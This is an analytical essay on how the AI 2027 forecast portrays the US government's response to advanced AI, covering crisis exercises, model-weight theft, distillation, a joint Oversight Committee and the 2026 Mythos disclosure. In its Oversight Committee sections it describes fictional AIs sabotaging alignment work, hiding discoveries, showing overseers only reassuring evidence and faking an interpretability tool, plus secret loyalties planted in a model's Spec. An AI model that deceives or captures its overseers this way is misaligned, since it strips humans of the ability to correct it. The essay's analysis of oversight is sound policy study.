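Researchers at RAND, a think tank that often works for the Pentagon, give the government more detailed roles. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a crisis exercise in which participants formed a National Security Council Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the President. A companion report, also titled *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), describes six runs of another scenario. A simulated National Security Advisor led the discussion, staff presented options, and the participants recommended a course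 of action to the President. This design leaves more room for disagreement among officials. But every run starts with the committee already facing an acute crisis, so the exercises cannot show how long real officials would take to notice one.

Another game, Intelligence Rising, has a longer research record. In *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025) drew on facilitators' experience to look for recurring patterns in 43 games over four years. A similar study of the *AI 2027* exercises would make it much easier to judge the scenario's account of the government's role.

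### Is this government too slow and too dependent on one company?

Critics can object that a real administration would learn more, and sooner, than the one in *AI 2027*. OpenBrain's American rivals are three to nine months behind and have a strong incentive to warn officials about OpenBrain, but in the story they don't do so until July 2027, when it is too late. In reality, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to let the US AI Safety Institute test their models before release, and Egan and colleagues describe close cooperation since then. They also observe that other developers usually match a new capability soon after it first appears, so officials who study several labs can roughly estimate the leader's capabilities.

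But Egan and colleagues also provide the best defense of the forecast. In November 2025 they found that the government did not automatically receive information about frontier AI and lacked the technical capacity to assess new risks. Companies shared information voluntarily, and some shared much less than others. Google's and xAI's latest reports on their models did not explicitly mention sharing information with the government. CAISI received $10–20 million in the 2025 fiscal year, while its British counterpart was due to receive $88 million for 2026.

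Openness can also hurt a company. Anthropic drew criticism when it disclosed that its Claude Opus 4 model sometimes tried to report users' misconduct to the police or journalists, although several rival models turned out to do the same. Lawyers reportedly advised one frontier developer not to help the government assess chemical, biological and nuclear risks, because doing so might expose the company to liability or regulation.

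The 2024 testing agreements may have the same gap as OpenBrain's agreement with Britain. They gave officials access to models before public release, which does not help much if a company keeps its best model for internal use. It is therefore hard to fault AI 2027 for assuming that officials would depend on the labs for information. Its assumption that they would depend on a single lab is easier to criticize, at least while several companies remain close to the frontier, but once AI makes research 25 times faster, a rival three months behind may know little about what the leader has.

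The forecast also depends on the speed of AI progress. If the events of 2027 took five times as long, which the AI Futures Project considers plausible, the six months from February to August would become two and a half years. A President could plausibly wait six months after seeing Agent-2, but a wait of two and a half years, through a midterm or presidential election, is much harder to believe.

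Inference Magazine's *Review: AI 2027* instead criticizes the story's leaders as far too casual about the balance of power. It calls their behavior "extremely unrealistic", because great powers fear anything that undermines nuclear deterrence, including their own apparent success. The review quotes later scenes in which officials celebrate a coming victory over China. In August 2027, officials are more careful and worry about deterrence, but they ignore China's overtures, which a government with those worries would probably at least explore.

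The way the team wrote the story has another problem. A writer who always chooses the most likely next event will nearly always make the government seem passive, because dramatic intervention is rarely the most likely event in a given month. If the chance of a major intervention is 10% at each of the six steps in the table, restraint is the most likely choice every time, yet the chance of at least one intervention is about 47%. The President's restraint can therefore be a good guess at each step even when six restrained steps in a row are only slightly more likely than not.

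The AI Futures Project later changed the US government's reaction in *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, one of that scenario's smaller departures from *AI 2027*. The White House in *AI 2027* never withdraws an order, whereas Leicht, in *Locked Down*, describes the real government's moves in 2026 as "mad executive scrambles" that it often partly reverses.

*AI 2027* may also have influenced the government response it predicts. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez in a September 2025 interview that he wrote it partly to "wake up the world", and that he expects governments to be sufficiently alarmed before the end. More than a million people read it within a few weeks, including Vice President Vance. In the scenario, the White House has no such warning, and its officials still struggle to take superintelligence seriously in August 2027.

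## Theft of model weights as the trigger for escalation

In *AI 2027*, the President sees what Agent-2 can do and adds a few security terms to a contract. When China steals the model later that month, the President sends military staff into a private company and orders cyberattacks on a Chinese company, even though Agent-2 is no more capable than it was before the theft.

The theft of model weights is a useful trigger for a forecaster whose scenario needs the government to act quickly. It happens on a particular day, and a foreign government is to blame. The FBI, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies have decades of experience countering spies, so officials can respond without first accepting any theory about AI.

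Evidence of misalignment is much harder to act on than evidence of theft. After the theft in February, the AI Futures Project calls the signs of a state operation "unmistakable". In September 2027, Agent-3, which OpenBrain uses to monitor the newer Agent-4, finds that adding random noise to Agent-4 improves its work on some alignment tasks, as if Agent-4 had been sabotaging them. Probes of Agent-4's internal activity also suggest that it often thinks about deception and AI takeover, but the probes give false alarms. Each finding could have an innocent explanation, and some researchers and executives tell officials that the evidence is inconclusive.

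Real thefts may be less clear than those in the scenarios. Many national security experts told RAND (2024) that most attacks they knew of by well-resourced states had never become public. Sophisticated intruders usually go undetected in a network for years, so officials could learn of a theft late and disagree about who did it.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND's report *Securing AI Model Weights* drew on interviews with 32 experts. It sorts attackers into five classes by their resources and defines a security level (SL) for each. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to *AI 2027*, adds a numerical test, under which a company reaches a level if it has a 95% chance of stopping the corresponding class of attacker from stealing its model weights within two months.

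| Level | Attackers it should stop | Attackers' budget | When OpenBrain reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Up to $1,000 | Before the story begins |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Up to $10,000 | Before the story begins |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and disgruntled insiders | Up to $1 million | Mid-2026 |
| SL4 | Routine operations by foreign intelligence agencies | Up to $10 million | By August 2027 |
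| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Up to $1 billion | December 2027 |

In AI 2027, OpenBrain's security is two levels below what it needs on RAND's scale when China makes stealing Agent-2 a top priority. Dean put OpenAI and Anthropic at SL2 in December 2024, and thought Google might be at SL3. The upper levels of the scale are more speculative, because RAND's experts disagreed much more about what states can do than about what criminals can.

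Dean also polled people at a security workshop in November 2024. Of 27 respondents, 21 agreed that a state would most likely steal a frontier model from an American company before 2030. Seventeen thought no company would reach SL5 without both government help and a legal requirement or strong legal incentive. Attendees probably worry about theft more than most people, but the second result supports the view, shared by Hastings-Woodhouse, that labs may be unable to keep out foreign states on their own.

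Work on SL5 seems to be at an early stage. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, still in its first revision, aims for protection that could "plausibly" stop the most capable states. In an essay for the think tank IFP, some of RAND's authors have proposed a national effort to reach SL5.

### The decisions of February 2027

China's leaders make the first decision in mid-2026, when they consider whether to steal Agent-1 immediately or wait for a better model. They expect only one chance, since OpenBrain would notice a theft and tighten its security. They wait, then order the theft of Agent-2 once they recognize how important it is.

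OpenBrain's leaders then tell the White House about the theft. The story covers this decision in half a sentence, although a company could easily hesitate, since doing so invites the government to take over part of the company's security.

The officials who join the security team first try to prevent another theft. The simplest reliable measure would be to close every fast connection out of the data centers, but the AI Futures Project explains in a footnote that this would make large file transfers impractically slow. OpenBrain instead closes most outside connections and keeps the links it needs for training, with more monitoring and encryption. The United States accepts some risk of a second theft to keep its pace, even after losing its best model.

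The President's cyberattacks do no serious immediate damage because China has already moved 40% of its AI computing power into a single guarded zone cut off from outside networks. Dean expects American sabotage to work better later, cutting DeepCent's research speed by 10% in August and 40% in December. He expects Chinese sabotage to slow OpenBrain by only 5% in December.

Both countries also reposition military forces around Taiwan, which makes most of America's AI chips. The scenario does not explain who orders this or what either side hopes to gain beyond showing resolve.

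The theft has its largest effect on the government months later. By September, DeepCent is only two months behind OpenBrain, down from about six before the theft. When safety researchers want to stop using Agent-4, their opponents argue that a pause could hand the lead to China. This argument would be weaker if the United States were still six months ahead.

*Situational Awareness* describes a similar dilemma. Officials are considering a three-month delay because of ambiguous safety measurements when they learn that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead.

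Aschenbrenner thinks the discovery of Chinese spying is "fairly likely to be a major factor in the ultimate trigger" for The Project. In his account, officials discover broad infiltration of the labs, not necessarily a single theft, and both Congress and the national security agencies react. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, a small group handles the theft, and the President does not nationalize OpenBrain. How much government control follows a theft may therefore depend on how many people learn of it.

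### Would Washington find out and act?

The *AI 2027* scenario depends on the government learning of the theft quickly. In January 2025, Dean surveyed roughly ten workshop participants. On average, they gave a 47% chance that the government would find out within a month if a state stole frontier weights in 2027. They gave a 33% chance that the government would urgently raise security to SL5 within six months if it learned that China had stolen an AI with a perfect score on a standard hacking test.

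Multiplying these figures gives a chance of about 15% that a theft would be discovered quickly and lead to such an effort. The *AI 2027* response is less demanding, because Dean allows twelve months to reach SL5. Dean also raised the chance of a quick discovery because officials in the scenario already watch the labs closely. These adjustments are reasonable, but a poll of ten people is weak evidence either way.

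### Known thefts and leaks up to December 2026

No public evidence shows that a state has stolen the weights of a leading American model. RAND counted one, arguably two, leaks of models that were among the most capable of their time, from Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in early 2024. Two senators wrote to Meta's chief executive to ask about the first leak, but the federal government did little else in response.

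OpenAI did the opposite of OpenBrain after a 2023 breach, in which a hacker got into an internal forum and took details about the company's technology. The New York Times reported in 2024 that executives had told staff but not the FBI, because they thought the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

In March 2024, federal prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with copying confidential files about the company's AI computing systems while secretly working with Chinese companies. A jury convicted him in January 2026. The case caused no diplomatic crisis, despite its clear link to China.

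A spy can also steal research methods without copying any files. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) warns that some methods can leak through a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen, so the public record probably misses many such leaks.

### Training on the outputs of American models

The main dispute between Washington and Beijing over copied AI in 2026 concerned distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. AI companies routinely distill their own models, but American officials object when Chinese companies use disguised accounts to distill American models in violation of the owners' terms of use.

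The dispute grew after the Chinese company Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model. *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026) reports that on July 21 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened to sanction Chinese labs that built their models on "theft". The next day the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable model.

On September 8, the NSA, CISA and FBI published a warning titled *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies named six Chinese companies and judged that they had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", a weaker claim than saying that Beijing ordered the campaigns. They advised American labs to detect suspicious accounts, subtly alter the answers those accounts receive, and share information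 with one another.

China denied the accusations, and a meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping remained scheduled for later that month, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). Bessent took some comfort from the copying, telling an audience in Dallas that the Chinese "can never get ahead of us". Martindale's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that China also threatened countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models.

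Experts disagree about how much China gained from distillation. The NSA, CISA and FBI call it the "critical core" of these companies' work. Fedasiuk thinks it explains less than many people in Washington believe, and credits DeepSeek's January 2025 breakthrough mainly to a change in its own training methods. A reason for some caution about the agencies' warning is that it lists GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3. OpenAI released GPT-5 about seven months after the first version of R1, so at most it could have helped with later versions.

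Distillation is a poor trigger for a crisis because it is gradual and hard to measure. The agencies said it had been going on since at least late 2024, nearly two years before their warning. The response in 2026 is therefore only indirect evidence of how the US government would react to a sudden theft of weights.

### How Washington responded to earlier state hacks

Earlier attacks by foreign states are a better test, since officials often knew or strongly suspected who was responsible.

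| Target and year of discovery | Suspected state | Main public response |
|---|---|---|
| Sony Pictures, 2014 | North Korea | Sanctions within six weeks |
| Office of Personnel Management, 2015 | China | No sanctions; a US-China agreement against commercial cyber theft |
| Users of SolarWinds software, 2020 | Russia | Sanctions and ten expulsions after four months |
| Microsoft Exchange servers, 2021 | China | Joint condemnation with allies after four and a half months |
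| American telephone networks, 2024 | China | Sanctions on a Chinese company in January 2025 |

The United States did not publicly answer any of these with a military deployment. The 2015 hack exposed the personnel records of about 22 million people, yet Director of National Intelligence James Clapper said the United States would have done the same given the chance. Governments generally tolerate spying because they all do it. Some retaliation may have been secret, so the public record probably understates the American response.

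Someone who steals model weights obtains a working system, unlike someone who steals personnel files. The closest precedent is Soviet spying on the atomic bomb. After the first Soviet test in 1949, President Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb and did not attack the Soviet program. Sabotage also has a precedent. The United States and Israel are widely believed to have used the Stuxnet computer worm to damage Iran's uranium centrifuges, but their purpose was to slow a weapons program, not to punish a theft.

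The government's response inside OpenBrain is the most believable part of the episode. Officials have entered private systems over much smaller dangers. In 2021 the FBI, with a court's permission, removed malicious code from hundreds of private Microsoft Exchange servers without first asking their owners. Cyberattacks on DeepCent are plausible if the President already sees Chinese AI as a military threat. The military movements around Taiwan have the least evidence behind them, and a President who wanted a summit or a trade deal might well avoid them.

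### Strong Chinese models with public weights

Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download it. RAND points out that guarding copies of a model has no value once its developer has released it publicly. If Chinese companies can build and give away models nearly as capable as the best American ones, they have less to gain from stealing an American model.

How much time a theft saves depends on how far behind the thief is. DeepCent is six months behind and needs about a month to run Agent-2 efficiently, so the theft saves it roughly five months. A company two months behind would save about one. Even with Agent-2, DeepCent's research in August is half as fast as OpenBrain's, mainly because it has less computing power.

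Chinese open models have also changed the debate in Washington. Much of the debate Fedasiuk describes is about whether American companies should be allowed to use Chinese models. Nvidia's chief executive said they "absolutely" should when those models compete well on price. The strongest federal reactions to a new AI capability in 2026 followed Anthropic's own Mythos model and did not involve theft.

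These developments weaken the plot less if American companies keep their best models secret. OpenBrain reserves Agent-2 for its own research, where it triples the speed of algorithmic progress, so Chinese companies cannot query the model to distill it. The gap between publicly known American and Chinese models could then look small while the real gap grew, and stealing the weights would again be worth the risk.

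## AI 2027: the joint Oversight Committee

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's safety researchers write an internal memo in September 2027 arguing that Agent-4 may be working against them. In October a whistleblower gives the memo to the New York Times. The newspaper's story is the first the public hears of Agent-4, and it also reports evaluations of the model's skill at bioweapons, persuasion and most office work.

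In AI 2027, the memo becomes public, unlike the theft of Agent-2, which only a small group knew about. A fifth of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem, and Chinese and Russian propaganda bots feed public anger. Congress issues subpoenas. European leaders accuse the United States of creating a rogue AGI and hold summits to demand a pause, and India, Israel, Russia and China join them.

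In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the White House is already nervous before the leak because AI has repeatedly surprised it over the past year. Three worries then lead it to tighten its control: Agent-4 may be misaligned, OpenBrain may have become too powerful for a private company, and AI is taking jobs. AI does a quarter of the remote-work jobs that existed in 2024, though unemployment has risen by only one percentage point in a year. The committee the White House sets up could help with the first two worries, but it has no obvious bearing on jobs.

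### Oversight by contract

Officials create the Oversight Committee by amending the Pentagon's 2026 other transaction agreement (OTA) with OpenBrain. Several government employees join the company's leaders on what the AI Futures Project calls a joint management committee. OpenBrain signs because its leaders want to keep the President's favor. The White House then tells the public that the company used to be out of control but that the government has now established oversight.

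The White House also considers replacing OpenBrain's chief executive with someone it trusts, but backs off after intense employee protests. OpenAI's 2023 crisis is a good precedent, since nearly all of the staff threatened to leave unless the board brought Sam Altman back. But OpenAI needed its researchers, whereas most people at OpenBrain have been unable to contribute usefully since June 2027, so a walkout would hardly slow the company down. The protesters could still embarrass the White House or leak more documents, which may explain its retreat.

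In 2009 the government did force out the chief executive of General Motors, which needed federal money to survive. OpenBrain doesn't need the money.

### Two votes out of ten

The worried researchers ask the new committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4. They argue that years of progress are happening in weeks, and that the whole project depends on a system that may be misaligned. Their opponents again point to the inconclusive evidence and to DeepCent. The chief executive pretends to be neutral and proposes a compromise in which Agent-4 gets more safety training and closer monitoring while OpenBrain continues at almost full speed.

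The story then splits into two endings. In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, and by 2030 AI has killed nearly everyone. In the slowdown ending, it votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess, and people survive. If the same ten people vote in both endings, only two change sides. One changed vote would produce a tie, and the AI Futures Project does not say who would break it.

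In the slowdown ending, the majority acts out of fear of misalignment and because of immense public pressure. Both are also present in the race ending, so no event in the story explains why two members vote differently. The AI Futures Project added the slowdown ending after finishing the race ending, and the close vote is a convenient point for the two to diverge.

A 6–4 vote is compatible with a strong tendency to race, although the narrow margin can make the two outcomes look about equally likely. If each of the ten members independently had a 60% chance of voting to continue, the committee would vote to continue about 63% of the time, tie about 20% of the time and vote to slow down about 17% of the time.

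Real members would hear the same briefing and worry about the same President, so many of them would probably change their minds together. A forecaster should pay more attention to whatever could sway the whole group, such as the President's opinion or a clearer test result, than to the two members in the middle.

The story also doesn't say how many of the committee's ten members are officials, so readers cannot tell whether OpenBrain could outvote the government. The officials might not oppose the company anyway. The AI Futures Project's summary of the scenario says that the OpenBrain leaders and senior Pentagon officials deciding whether to slow down would lose a lot of power if they did. On this view, the committee's membership favors racing from the start. Nobody on it clearly represents the workers, the allies or the members of Congress who are demanding that AI stop.

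### Where the committee gets its evidence

After the vote to continue, OpenBrain makes some quick fixes, and the warning signs disappear. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, that is loyal to Agent-4. Agent-5 is excellent at predicting which evidence would alarm or reassure the committee, and it supplies only the reassuring kind. The committee approves giving it more autonomy.

The committee is captured, meaning that those it should oversee steer it instead. This happens without bribery or mind control, because the members have already decided that things are probably fine and rely on tests that the AI helped build. One of these is a fake tool for reading the model's thoughts, which gives accurate results whenever researchers check it but falsely shows that the model's intentions are harmless.

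In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain cuts off the shared memory that half a million copies of Agent-4 use to coordinate. It also brings in several dozen outside experts, about five times the expertise it had before. They isolate older copies of the model and ask each one the same questions about its research. Because the copies cannot agree on a story, they contradict one another. OpenBrain learns from their lies that Agent-4 was hiding its discoveries to make the next system loyal to itself, and shuts it down.

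In AI 2027, the strongest evidence of misalignment appears only after the committee has voted to slow down, so a committee that waited for proof before slowing down would never get it. This lesson is more useful to real officials than the vote count, because they could arrange independent testing in advance. The technical board that Hastings-Woodhouse proposed for a national project would be better placed to arrange it than a committee of executives and Pentagon officials.

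### The government merges the rivals into OpenBrain

OpenBrain loses its lead because of the slowdown. In November the President uses the Defense Production Act to shut down the AGI projects of the five American companies closest behind OpenBrain and sell most of their computing power to it. As in the August contingency plan, this raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%, five times DeepCent's share. American companies have about 70% in total, but the other 20% or so is too scattered to consolidate or too important for other uses.

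Unlike in August, officials can now rely on the rivals' chief executives to cooperate. The executives do not sue, and they accept token payments. In return, they and much of their staff join OpenBrain under new leadership. The AI Futures Project says in a footnote that this cooperation makes the plan politically and legally possible.

The executives have some reason to cooperate. Their companies are falling behind, they distrust OpenBrain's safety record, and they might value a seat on the committee more than a company that is losing the race. They also know the President could act against them if they refuse.

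The companies' shareholders have much less reason to agree. The AI Futures Project puts the cost of the world's active AI computing power at $1 trillion in 2026, so the 30% that changes hands would be worth about $300 billion, and more by late 2027. Shareholders who received a token payment while their chief executive gained a share of control over superintelligence would almost certainly sue. All five companies also have to agree. If each independently had an 80% chance of agreeing, the chance that all five would agree is about 33%. The President could probably proceed without one of the smaller companies, but a single holdout could start the lawsuit that the plan is meant to avoid.

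An order under the Act would be useful even if the executives agreed, because the law protects companies from liability for obeying one. This protection might help them against claims from customers whose contracts they break, and perhaps from shareholders. The Congressional Research Service lists it among the few provisions exempt from the Act's expiry date.

The President could also choose a voluntary agreement, in which competitors cooperate on a defense problem under government supervision. Mehra points out that the Act allows such agreements even where they would normally violate antitrust law. This protection is permanent too, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Defense Production Act of 1950, Before Passage of P.L. 113-172*. The Pentagon has shown interest in these agreements. *Pentagon aims to sidestep potential 'collusion' through Defense Production Act* (Roque,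 2026) reports that an assistant secretary said in June 2026 that they would let companies "communicate and work together, essentially collude" on supply problems. Voluntary agreements are better suited to joint planning than to a permanent merger, but they would be easier to defend in court than the forced sale in the story.

A President might well try the forced sale anyway. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, complains that administrations of both parties have turned the law into a "general-purpose tool of presidential economic intervention". An amendment drafted in June by a member of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would limit government control over the general distribution of any material to one year, with a possible extension of 180 days. That limit would make no difference in the scenario, because superintelligence arrives five months after the President's order.

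### Which power grabs the rules prevent

By this point in AI 2027, the committee has five to ten technology executives and five to ten government officials, including the President. Some of them fantasize about taking over the world, though they would not describe it that way. An executive might think the President will order the AIs to obey him personally unless the executive acts first, while the President might think that nobody elected the executive.

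The simplest way to seize power would be to give the AIs a secret loyalty. A few people with access to the Spec, the document that sets out an AI's goals and rules, could add hidden instructions to obey them. The AIs would seem to serve everyone while they spread through the government and the army, and would build successors with the same loyalty. In the scenario, nobody has tried this yet, partly because potential plotters fear that their allies or the AIs would betray them. OpenBrain's newer models also reason in readable English, which makes a secret loyalty harder to hide.

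The committee adopts several rules to keep its members from plotting against one another.

| Rule | What it makes harder | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| The full committee must approve changes to the Spec | One executive, or the President, secretly puts himself in command | The members together put themselves in command |
| AIs should not help with unapproved changes to future AIs' goals | A secret loyalty passes from one model to the next | The committee approves such a change |
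| All members, their staff and their AI assistants can read the logs, except consumers' data | One member plots against the rest with superintelligent advice | Members plot together against outsiders, who cannot read the logs |
| The committee's formal orders outrank those of individual leaders | One leader turns the AIs against the committee | The committee turns the AIs against anyone else |

These sensible rules help in the 2028 election by preventing any member from secretly consulting the new AI, which could be the best campaign adviser in history. The members support different candidates, so they agree to give both major parties equal access. Some agree out of principle, and others because they fear that a colleague would otherwise go to the press.

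The rules do much less for people outside the committee. In May 2028 OpenBrain releases a superhuman model to the public without disclosing that the model has instructions to improve people's feelings about AI. The committee has to approve changes to the Spec, so it presumably knows. By September few of its members support the opposition candidate, and fair treatment of that candidate depends on the goodwill of people who mostly want the other side to win.

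"Full committee" could mean a majority or every member. If every member must agree, any one of them can block a power grab, but a dishonest member can also block a correction to the Spec. The committee decided what to do about Agent-4 by majority vote.

The AI Futures Project does not think this arrangement could last. People would eventually understand how much power the committee had and demand it back. The members would then have to give it up or use the AIs to end democracy, and the AI Futures Project considers both plausible. Some members may prefer to share power, while others may be ambitious or afraid that an investigation would expose their past crimes. The AIs could also give them a nearly risk-free and bloodless way to stay in charge.

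In its summary, AI 2027 calls this part of the hopeful slowdown ending "OpenBrain Committee Takeover" and says the committee "thankfully" uses its power in a way that is largely good for the world. The AI Futures Project does not recommend this ending. It endorses the decision to slow down but not many of the choices that follow, and says the ending relies on optimistic technical assumptions, luck and "virtuous people winning power struggles". It is therefore unfair to criticize the group for proposing rule by committee, though critics can fairly ask whether the forecast is realistic.

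### Is the committee legal?

The October committee is fairly easy to defend, because OpenBrain agrees to it in a contract. The officials who join could need a waiver, because federal ethics law otherwise bars them from taking part in decisions that affect the finances of a company they serve as directors. Shareholders could also object that state law leaves the management of a company to its board. Careful lawyers could probably deal with both problems.

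The November committee, however, raises constitutional questions. It controls the most powerful military technology in the country, and half or more of its members may be private executives. Under the Constitution's Appointments Clause, only the President, the courts or the heads of departments can appoint people to continuing posts with significant federal authority, and the Senate must confirm the most senior ones, but the executives got their seats by negotiating for them. The Supreme Court has also been hostile to laws that let companies govern their competitors. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), it struck down a law that let large coal producers help set wages and hours for smaller ones.

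Government lawyers would answer that the committee only manages a contractor's product, and that the President can end the contract at any time. That argument is reasonable while the AIs write software, but it becomes weak once they run weapons.

The committee's formal orders outrank those of any individual leader, apparently including the President, who is commander in chief. A majority made up mostly of executives could therefore outvote him on the use of a military AI. No court would accept that private citizens can overrule the President on a military order, but the AIs follow the Spec, so they might obey the committee even when the law required them to obey the President.

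### Who could remove its members?

AI 2027 describes no fixed terms for committee members and no procedure for removing them. Under ordinary law, the President can dismiss most of the officials, and Congress can impeach them and the President. A company's board can dismiss its executives, but the boards of rival companies may have little say once their AI projects have merged into OpenBrain. Voters can replace the President in 2028, but not the executives.

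Congress never votes on the committee, and nobody challenges it in court. When the opposition candidate argues in 2028 that Congress should control the AI, the Vice President replies that Congress would be much too slow, and most voters accept this. The AI Futures Project also considers the courts too slow, but it seems to dismiss them too quickly, because the steel companies won their case against Truman in less than eight weeks. The President's order in November comes about five months before superintelligence, so a shareholder or a dismissed employee who sued at once might get a ruling in time. Secrecy would be the greater difficulty, since the government could refuse to disclose the evidence such a case needs.

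A ruling would also have little effect if all the AIs in the government and the army opposed it. The AI Futures Project thinks Congress would have real influence only if the committee were divided, because neither side could then use the AIs freely. Disagreement among the members would be the safeguard, and each resignation or purge would weaken it.

### Real joint bodies

The United States has often put its representatives inside private companies or brought executives into government.

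| Body | Legal basis | The government's role |
|---|---|---|
| Union Pacific Railroad, from 1864 | Act of Congress | Five directors |
| War Industries Board, 1917–18 | Executive action | Officials and businessmen jointly set priorities for industry |
| Comsat, a satellite company, from 1962 | Act of Congress | Three of 15 directors, whom the Senate confirmed |
| Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, from 2008 | Act of Congress | A federal agency took over the powers of boards and shareholders |
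| Security committees at foreign-owned defense contractors | Security rules and agreements | The Pentagon approves outside directors |
| U.S. Steel, from 2025 | Agreement over a foreign takeover | A golden share with vetoes, and one director |

The security committees match the legal method most closely, because companies accept them to keep classified work. Their members are private citizens with security clearances, and their main job is protecting secrets. This gives the Pentagon people it can rely on inside the company without making its own officials responsible for the business. A more cautious White House might have started with a similar committee at OpenBrain.

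The War Industries Board is a better match for the November committee. Businessmen advised the government on purchases from their own industries, and critics soon complained about conflicts of interest. In 1917 Congress restricted the practice, and the board separated the officials who handled purchases from the committees that represented industry. The executives on the Oversight Committee have a similar conflict of interest because they judge the safety of their own product, but no one in the scenario objects to it.

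Government seats do not guarantee good oversight either. Union Pacific's government directors failed to stop insiders from enriching themselves through Crédit Mobilier, a construction company that charged the railroad inflated prices. Some members of Congress had accepted shares in Crédit Mobilier.

The golden share in U.S. Steel gives the government clearer powers than a committee seat would, because its terms list the decisions that need government consent. The government obtained the share because a Japanese company wanted to buy U.S. Steel, and the President can block foreign takeovers on security grounds. The government has no such leverage over an American lab that is not for sale.

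Congress created the strongest of these arrangements, the one at Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, by statute during a financial crisis. The federal agency still controlled both companies in 2025. If that is any guide, the most credible part of the forecast is that a committee formed in an emergency would continue after the emergency ended.

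## The Mythos episode of 2026 and other moments that change the government's mind

In *AI 2027*, the White House knows about Agent-2's hacking ability for eight months before it puts officials on a committee with OpenBrain's executives, and it does so only after a newspaper reports on a leaked memo. A wake-up moment is an event, like this leak, that changes both what people in government believe about AI and what they do. The forecasts rely on five main kinds of wake-up moment.

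| Wake-up moment | Main example | Jump or slow build-up | What the government does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous demonstration | AIs that hack or help make bioweapons, in *Situational Awareness* | Several jolts within a build-up | Begins to discuss a Manhattan Project |
| Theft | China steals Agent-2 in *AI 2027* | Jump | Sends staff into OpenBrain and attacks DeepCent |
| Visible leap in research speed | August 2027 in *AI 2027* | Build-up that officials notice late | Tightens export controls and makes contingency plans |
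| Leak | The safety memo in *AI 2027* | Jump | Creates the Oversight Committee |
| Mass job loss | AI takes over remote work in *AI 2027* | Slow build-up | Offers job training and unemployment insurance |

Officials learn much more from some of these events than from others. The theft mostly changes the President's view of China and of OpenBrain's security. The rise in research speed reveals far more about AI, but officials take months to grasp it. Even in the gradual path that Cheng and Katzke predict, shocks start each step.

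### Anthropic's disclosure in April 2026

The first real alarm comparable in scale to these came on April 7, 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. Anthropic gave the model to 11 large technology companies and other organizations, and to more than 40 others that maintain important software, so they could repair their systems before other developers built similar models.

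Britain's AI Security Institute soon provided outside evidence. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended target.

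An attacker has to find a weakness in software and then write an exploit, the code that takes advantage of it. The research group Epoch AI examined the two skills separately in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It combined about fifteen benchmarks that mostly measure exploit writing and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

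The gain in finding flaws is less clear. Publicly recorded serious flaws at 21 notable organizations exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May. But Anthropic had promised up to $100 million in free use of Mythos Preview, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much on the search. In curl, heavily audited software that other AI tools had already scanned, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the model's main advantages in this work were probably fewer false alarms and better judgment of which flaws matter.

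Senior officials acted before any of this analysis was available. On the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell met the heads of Wall Street banks at the Treasury to warn them about Mythos and similar models, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). Anthropic had already been discussing the model with the government, so the two men probably knew more than the public did, but they still relied largely on the company's account of its own product. Epoch AI published its review on June 11, nine days after the President signed an executive order in response.

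### Who pushed for review and who resisted

The Trump administration spent its first year dismantling Biden's AI safety policies. By early May, the White House was considering giving the government a formal role in vetting new models before release. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) attributes the change to Mythos and the models catching up with it.

Mythos was one of several causes of the shift. Axios's *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) cites a source who said that a security framework for the government's own use of AI was in the works before the model appeared. Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) reports that Mythos accelerated existing work under White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles, who met Anthropic's chief executive in April. David Sacks, the strongest opponent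 of regulation in the White House, had left his post as AI czar in March. The Week's press round-up *AI* lists Mythos, his departure and new rules in other countries as explanations for the shift. The alarm therefore reached a White House that already had a draft policy and had just lost that policy's main critic, so a similar disclosure a year earlier might have achieved less.

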